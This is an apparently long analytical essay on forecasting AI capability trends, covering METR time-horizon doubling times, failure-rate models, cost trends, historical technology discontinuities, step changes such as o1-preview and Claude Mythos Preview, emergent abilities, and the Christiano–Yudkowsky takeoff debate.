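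For *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment with 122 volunteers in April 2020. Each volunteer saw graphs of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The right answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Some graphs had an ordinary axis and others a log scale, and the axis ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. Volunteers underestimated most on ordinary axes that ran to 10,000, where the early growth looked flat. On log scales, their estimates were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, but the log scale helped less with faster ones.

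The way growth is presented also affects how accurately people estimate it. In an experiment by Schonger and Sele (2021), *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group learned that an epidemic was growing by 26% a day and another that it was doubling every three days, nearly the same rate. The right answer for both was about a million cases. The median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and 90% of the first group underestimated, compared with 67% of the second. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that showing people a falling series instead of a rising one also reduced the error considerably, although only about a quarter of them continued the numbers correctly.

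METR's chart uses a log scale and a headline doubling time, two of the formats that reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. A reader who still judges next year's progress by intuition loses much of the benefit.

These experiments justify distrust of intuitive forecasts, but they cannot show that any particular cautious forecast of AI is wrong. The researchers chose the formula, so the correct answer was exponential by design, though Hutzler and colleagues built in a gradual slowdown, which they expected to make the task easier. AI forecasters don't know which formula applies. Real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, and someone who expects AI progress to slow may likewise be reasoning about limits rather than misjudging a curve. Distinguishing bias from reasonable caution requires a record of forecasts and outcomes.

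### The record of expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has been building such a record. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute published the results of the panel's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

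Experts in the survey forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast almost five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

A reader of the post reasonably objected that the problem set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the question, the best four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added two to the models' collective total. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval around its score runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the best score counts even if later sets prove harder, so one easy set could settle the question. The forecast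 for 2026 was too low, but the five-year gap probably exaggerates the error.

The forecasts come close to equal yearly gains. One problem out of 15 is about 7%, so the median expert forecasts amount to a gain of 7 points in the first year and then about 5 points a year until 2030. These are medians for separate dates, so no single expert necessarily held that view. Assuming equal gains is risky for a test on which models score 7%, because near the bottom of a percentage scale, steady progress in ability produces growing gains in score, as on the invented hard benchmark.

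In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts). Forecasts were too low on all four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench Pro. Random mistakes would not often produce that pattern, though the four results are not fully independent because the same general improvement in models drives them all. Not everyone shared the median view, as the top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard by 2030.

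*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on its eighth survey, includes forecasts of near-term progress on METR's time horizon. These will be a harder test because the measure has no ceiling, so adding equal gains and multiplying by equal factors soon give very different predictions. The forecasts will be hard to score, however, because METR's recent measurements have been so uncertain.

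### When a straight line is the right tool

Every smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough period. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and an analyst extends it at its current rate in a straight line on a linear scale. The forecast is about 1% too low after one month, 15% after four months and 62% after a year. Measurements of time horizons are uncertain by much more than 15%, so a linear forecast is about as good as an exponential one for the next few months, but not by the end of a year.

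A straight line can last longer on a latent scale, which a statistical model infers from test results, because such a scale has no built-in ceiling. Epoch's ECI is one example. Two years of steady gains make the line a sensible default for the ECI, unless several new records in a row fall well outside the prediction interval. To forecast what models will be able to do, an analyst still has to convert the index into a practical measure, and that conversion may be far from linear.

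Straight lines also work in the middle of a percentage scale, because the S-curve that steady progress traces on a benchmark stays within two points of a straight line between 20% and 80%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay responding to charts by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, shows the errors that come from fitting exponentials there instead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Mollick's exponential curve was too high for each of the latest eight models, and the essayist judged that a straight line would fit better and a logistic curve better still. On GDPval, another benchmark Mollick charted, the exponential was due to pass 100% within weeks. The essay is right about the curves, but it also treats their flattening as evidence that AI is improving more slowly. Percentage scores flatten near 100% regardless of the pace of progress.

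## Equal multiples each year: the exponential framework

METR's time horizons are the leading case for exponential progress. Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or almost twelve doublings in about six years. An analyst who accepts the exponential shape still has to choose a doubling time, and METR's figures range from three to seven months.

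### METR's regression

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues fitted a straight line, log h = α + βd, to the logarithm of each model's 50% time horizon h against its release date d. The doubling time, log 2 divided by the slope β, was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The team was more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would delay each milestone by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years, but leave the doubling time unchanged. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope. One of the main authors acknowledged in METR's January note that most of the longer tasks had no human completion times, so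 errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

The team also checked whether the trend depended on its choice of tasks. It scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, horizons doubled about every 70 days. The researchers suspected this doubling time was too short, because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easiest tasks.

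They claimed this rate of improvement only for tasks like these, not for all work, and they did not claim that the trend would last. They called their extrapolation naive and attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work.

### How much the window matters

Even in the original data, o3 was above the long-run line. If the old trend still held, a gap that large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. The seven models from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of 143 days, but the team had little confidence in a figure based on so few models.

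In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with its expanded task set. The yearly factor in the table below is 2^(365/D), where D is the doubling time in days.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 11-fold |
| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 130.8 days | 7-fold | 48-fold |
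| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 300-fold |

At the first row's growth rate, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours in two years, or a day and a half of work. At the last row's rate, it grows to 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. All four rows assume exponential growth, so the difference comes almost entirely from which models the analyst includes.

A trend fitted over a long window averages over any change of pace, so it can describe a period that has ended. A short window includes few models. Analysts also often choose its starting date after seeing where the line bends, which favours a steep slope. The doubling time since 2023 is a reasonable compromise for short forecasts, but its 95% interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to growth of between 11-fold and 5-fold a year. METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024. More recent reports fall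 between the last two rows. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the newest models.

The January figures predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is at most a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen even the shortest doubling time by just a few days.

### Exponentially growing inputs

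Exponential growth in resources is one possible cause of exponential progress. If the logarithm of the time horizon h rises linearly with the logarithm of compute C, then h = c·C^α, where c is a constant and α measures the returns. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the horizon grows by a factor of g^α each year. This is the theory of logarithmic returns again, with the capability score converted into hours.

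Inputs have grown this way. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

With fourfold growth in inputs, the sevenfold growth in horizons since 2023 would require an α of 1.4. The estimate is crude, because a dollar buys more computing power each year, companies also spend on serving customers, and better algorithms improve models without extra compute. But horizons have grown faster than spending, so spending alone explains the trend only if returns are increasing.

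As in Nesov's argument, progress slows when growth in compute slows. If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, and α did not change, the horizon would take twice as long to double. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker describes a simple model he built with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, which implies that slower growth in compute could substantially delay AI milestones. The model assumes that all progress in algorithms ultimately depends on compute, an assumption he concedes may be too strong. He now thinks AI will reach remarkable milestones before any such slowdown has time to matter.

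### The half-life model

Another explanation starts from the way attempts fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps using tools, has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task. The minutes are those a person would need, not the agent's own running time. The chance of success is then

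p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days without failing.

In this model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. If the failure rate halves every seven months, each horizon doubles every seven months, which fits METR's doubling times of 207 days at 50% success and 204 days at 80%. The model does not explain why the failure rate should keep falling by the same proportion, though growing inputs might explain it.

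Ord's suggested mechanism is that a long task consists of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. METR's sample of failed attempts suggests that agents have become better at recovering. In 12 of its 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, whereas o1 did so in 2 of its 32.

Setting p to 0.8 in the model gives t = h × log 0.8/log 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR's data can test this prediction. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The other figures are METR's published estimates.

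| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 0.19 |

The measured 80% horizon is shorter than predicted in all four cases, but it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so results on long tasks can shift it. Barry's alternative curves, which shortened recent 50% horizons and lengthened 80% horizons, could close much of the gap. But the updated LessWrong post claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If so, the half-life model's error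 is much larger than the table shows.

Hamilton (2026) tested the model more directly by fitting METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It can be written as

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. He put the typical k at about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon, near the middle of the measured ratios.

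Ord's explanation of the trend still holds after this change. Hamilton found no clear link between k and model size; newer models did better because their failure rate was lower throughout a task. When k is 0.6, cutting the failure rate by about a third at every point in a task doubles the horizon, so steady percentage cuts still produce exponential growth.

Hamilton reads the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go. The fits cannot confirm this, because they use only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. Ord had already raised another possible explanation in his original paper. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The failure rate will then appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within every task.

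People's success rates fall more slowly still as tasks get longer, with a k of 0.37. In METR's data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, but under his model the rate should be squared.) The slower decline may reflect better recovery from mistakes, or the pooling of results from people with different abilities.

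The choice of model matters most for work that requires high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes if the failure rate is constant and about 50 seconds under a Weibull model with k = 0.6. METR's logistic curve gives a third figure, and it does not clearly fit the data better than the Weibull. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 language models, and each fitted seven better.

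### Trusting straight lines

Neither explanation guarantees that the doublings will continue. The case for extending the trend anyway rests mainly on experience. Becker says that most people, including those who now trust straight lines on log charts, distrusted them at first. Those who changed their minds did so after noticing that the lines had predicted AI progress better than their own guesses.

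Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued along similar lines in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Extending METR's trend, he predicted that models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, and Barry's adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes fell slightly short. A time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, so these figures support the trend he used more than his prediction as worded.

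The long-run trend was less accurate. Starting from o3's revised horizon of 2 hours, a 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of about five and a half hours by the release of Opus 4.6. The 143-day figure, in which METR had little confidence, gives about eight and a half hours, which is within the range of the later estimates. Growth remained exponential, but forecasts based on the long-run rate would have been too low.

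Becker also suggests starting from the assumption that AI improves at a similar rate in every field, even where it is far behind. According to METR's January note, horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of five to seven doublings, or three to four years at the long-run pace. Two of Becker's METR colleagues compared growth rates in different fields, and he finds the rates strikingly similar, though he considers the comparison mostly illustrative. He would extend the assumption to writing quality and research taste, but he does not think it is literally true.

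Tasks that require judgment will be a harder test of this assumption. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how far behind the models were on a single date, but not how fast they are catching up. To test Becker's assumption, METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models.

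Selection bias is also a risk, since people remember the trend lines that stayed straight. A commenter under Becker's essay recalled Gordon Moore's remark that "Moore's Law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a log chart.

A forecaster who expects a straight line to continue must still decide which line to extend. Becker doubts that new training methods caused the apparent acceleration around 2024. He argues that with about 20 useful data points it could be luck, or that METR's tasks may have come to resemble the ones companies train their models on. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, recommends watching the slope rather than the latest point, because it hardly matters whether the current horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That difference is indeed small, at less than half a doubling. But the slope is also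 uncertain, and over two years that uncertainty affects a forecast far more than the difference between 12 and 16 hours does.

### The cost of longer horizons

METR runs each model until extra computing power stops improving its results, without trying to keep the cost down. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that the trend might therefore show what is possible rather than practical, much as Formula 1 does for cars. He estimated that over seven years the best models had grown 4,000-fold in size and the text they generated per task about 100,000-fold.

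Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so higher total costs are not a problem in themselves. Ord therefore divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need. If this hourly rate stays constant as horizons grow, AI remains equally competitive with human labour, but if it rises, the newest capabilities become less and less economical.

He read the rates off a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 evaluation, in which a human engineer cost $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each model was cheapest, the rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3. They were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Half the attempts at that length fail, so each success would cost twice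 as much per hour of human work.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but he had few models to compare and did not plot costs against release dates. He also suspected that METR had overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models, which were the most expensive on the chart.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's comparison could not show how quickly a given capability gets cheaper, because all the models in it were state of the art when they came out. Epoch estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process)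 in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token cost more in December, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Epoch concedes that new capabilities can be expensive at first, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones, which would exaggerate the fall in prices.

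Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection. If a model takes on a task twice as long at twice the cost, its cost relative to a person's stays the same, and the same improvement could be repeated indefinitely. Gains become unsustainable only when they depend on spending a growing share of the human cost. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, but its charts use invented data. Ord's hourly rate already allows for task length, so the objection does not refute him. Settling the matter would require measuring how horizons have grown at a fixed fraction of human cost.

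Ord and Epoch could both be right, because the cost of setting a record can rise while the cost of matching an old one falls. At Epoch's rates, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in about six to eight months. If every record cost the same multiple of the human rate, affordable capability would trail the records by a constant delay and double just as fast.

If the multiple kept growing, the delay would grow too. Suppose the hourly cost of a new record doubled every year while the cost of matching any given record fell fivefold a year. Each year's records would then take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If record capability doubled every seven months, affordable capability would still grow exponentially, but it would double about every ten months.

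## Step changes: telling a jump from a trend

People often call a surprising new model a step change without saying whether they mean a level shift (a one-off jump) or a slope change (a lasting change of pace). It may be neither. Capability may have risen as smoothly as before but crossed a usefulness threshold, the point at which a technology becomes good enough for some purpose and its effects jump.

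Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year. A level shift of 5 points makes every later milestone arrive six months sooner. A slope change from 10 to 15 points a year makes a milestone 30 points away arrive one year sooner, and one 60 points away two years sooner. Crossing a usefulness threshold doesn't make any milestone arrive sooner, though it may be what people notice most.

Early aviation shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that planes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first had the range to fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. The plane that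 made the crossing in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

Such jumps can be predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to reach the other side of the Atlantic. Anyone who saw that rocket speeds were growing faster than plane speeds could have forecast a jump in the record when rockets reached that speed.

### Measuring a jump in years

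Grace was reporting on a larger project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which a research group looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group needed a way to compare jumps in bridge spans with jumps in explosives, so it converted them all into years of progress at the previous rate:

J = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here y₀ and y₁ are the old and new records, t₀ and t₁ are their dates, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. In the group's example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation applies to the logarithm of the quantity.

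Whether progress counts as a jump depends heavily on the measure. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of sending a 140-character message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Whether something counts as a jump depends just as much on the expected shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. Warships of the period fit an accelerating curve better, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

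### How common jumps have been

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It counted a jump of at least 10 years as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large, and it called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. The group found 88 substantial jumps, caused by 63 events. Ten of those events caused jumps that were both large and robust, including these seven:

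| Event | Measure | Jump | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years | New physics, huge investment, a critical mass |
| First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years | Cable replaced ships |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 years | Distance threshold |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 years | One engineer's ambition |
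| Non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 years | Distance threshold |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 years | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| YBCO superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 years | New class of materials |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but this share is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only 14% of progress on average. Neither of the two AI trends had one. Chess programs' ratings had no jump of even 10 years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and is famous as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend.

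Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

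### The baseline problem: o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, is a good test case. In the scores Epoch AI published for an analysis of data up to December 2025, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of about 3.3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.2. The table converts this 5.2-point gain into months of progress at four different rates.

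| Baseline | Points a year | Worth of the gain | Jump after subtracting 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 19 months | 16 months |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 13 months | 10 months |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8.3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Epoch's trend after April 2024 | 15.5 | 4 months | 1 month |

Measured against the slowest baseline, o1-preview delivered more than a year and a half of progress in 12 weeks, but it was only slightly ahead of the rate that followed. The slowest baseline is the right comparison for judging how surprised people should have been in September 2024, since they could not have known the later rate. The later rate is more useful for judging whether o1-preview was an isolated leap or an early point on a steeper line.

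The scores are also uncertain. With Epoch AI's revised figures of September 2026, the slowest baseline gives 23 months instead of 19. The 90% interval for o1-preview's revised score runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so its gain could equal anywhere from nine months to three years of progress at the GPT-4-era rate, without counting the error in GPT-4's own score.

None of these jumps comes near AI Impacts' 10-year cutoff. At 3.3 points a year, ten years of progress would be 33 points, and the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was only about 24. The cutoff suits technologies with centuries of records better than an index that covers a few years, so for AI it makes more sense to report the jump in months and state the baseline.

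The test also works on time horizons. The horizon doubled twice in six months, from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured against METR's original doubling time of 207 days, Opus 4.6 was nearly eight months early. Measured against the doubling time since 2023, it was less than three months early, and by Barry's adjusted estimate it was on time.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI also tested for a lasting change of pace. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 break dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The index rose by 8.3 points per year until that date and by 15.5 per year after it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines beat a single line in 80% to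 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra break.

That is fairly good evidence that the pace increased, but weaker evidence about when. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September. Taken literally, the interval would rule out those models as the cause, although Epoch describes the break and their release as roughly coinciding.

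The method may have made the date too early. Because the two lines have to meet, the fit can only approximate a sudden jump with a steeper slope that starts earlier. One data point may have had the same effect. The dataset listed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, at 132.3, with a date in May 2024. Epoch AI's newer data list two versions of the model, the May one at 127.2 and the September one at 132.7. The older dataset seems to have given the May release the September version's score, about four months too early.

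Epoch estimates that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. This is partial confirmation at best, because both measures rely heavily on programming and similar work and could share the same bias.

Fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning can show a jump between them. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The reasoning line also rises faster, by about 14 points a year compared with about 6, so within about seven months the faster pace had added more than the initial jump. Epoch AI compared eight possible curves and also found both a jump and a faster trend on three of its four measures.

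The lower slope is somewhat suspect, however, because GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than Epoch AI has recorded for any model since, and this flattens the early part of the trend. In the September 2026 data, the record for models without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It rose by 11 points over the next year, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, almost as fast as reasoning models have improved since. Much of the apparent change in slope may therefore have begun before reasoning models and partly without them, so the claim of a one-off jump is easier to defend than the claim of a faster trend.

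### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, described a "slope change" on the company's internal index but added that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

The size of the change depended on where Anthropic put the break. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends mainly on a single two-month gap. A one-off jump and a change in slope look identical over one gap, so results from later models are needed to tell them apart. Even on the lower estimate, a lasting slope change would put Anthropic's best model six to seven points higher after another six months than a one-off jump would.

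Opus 4.7, the next public release, came out nine days after the announcement and was back on the old trend. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's frontier, because a company can release a weaker model after a stronger one. The unreleased models in METR's November assessment were better evidence, and they favoured a lasting change of pace. According to the findings Zvi quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That weakens another explanation for a one-off jump, that Anthropic had briefly spent more than usual on training.

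Marcus's view that Mythos was close to the ECI trend came from a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so Naam used a rough conversion of Anthropic's internal scores to the public scale. A later public model's score is consistent with Marcus's view, though. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI, half a point above the trend for reasoning models.

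The two readings are compatible, because Anthropic was tracking its own models and Epoch was tracking the best model from any company. Anthropic's public models were about 2 points below the trend for reasoning models in February and almost 4 points below it in April and May. The company's best public score then rose by 4.8 points in the 12 days between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which is about four months of progress at the general rate. The record for the whole field rose by an ordinary 0.8 points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7.

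Anthropic's Mythos model may have crossed a usefulness threshold in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find vulnerabilities on its own, and partners in its Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix them.

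Disclosures can rise sharply without a jump in capability, though. Many organisations gained access to the model at about the same time and used it on code that had accumulated bugs for years, so a modest improvement could produce a large spike. The spike could then fade as the backlog clears, even if models keep getting better. To show that capability had jumped, a researcher would have to test successive models on the same vulnerabilities and apply the years-of-progress test to the results.

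### Emergent abilities

An earlier dispute was about jumps between model sizes rather than between release dates. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), where scores rose sharply.

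Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If errors are independent, the chance of success is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each part | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
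|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect answer | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A steady improvement in p therefore looks like a long failure followed by sudden success. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's progress became smooth. Larger test sets also showed that some small models that had appeared to score zero were doing better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

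Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because some classification tasks also showed jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later gave them some support in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by their error in predicting text and found that, on certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules.

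Such thresholds can sometimes be predicted. Charlie Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), found that extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models. In some cases, this let them predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues' result is a strong reason to distrust a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score as evidence of a sudden rise in ability. The rise still matters in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is no use to someone who needs correct sums. For that person, the model becomes useful about as abruptly as the score rises.

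### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, longtime researchers of the risks of advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether AI's largest effects will arrive gradually. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is extremely fast by ordinary standards, but he called it slow in contrast to a scenario in which AI hardly affects the economy until one system suddenly transforms it.

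His main reason was that a very good version of a technology usually follows a slightly worse one. If a highly capable AI would be worth a great deal, a somewhat less capable one should be worth a fair amount too, so many companies will compete to build it. Without the intermediate systems they build, progress might come in a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky argued that even if some measures of AI progress are smooth, people can't use them to predict when the important abilities will arrive or how much those abilities will matter. One of his analogies was the first nuclear reactor. A small, smooth increase in the average number of further fissions each fission causes, from slightly below one to slightly above one, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape brain led to science and spaceflight.

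Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology. He argued that people optimising directly for those abilities would leave fewer opportunities unexploited, so progress would involve fewer leaps.

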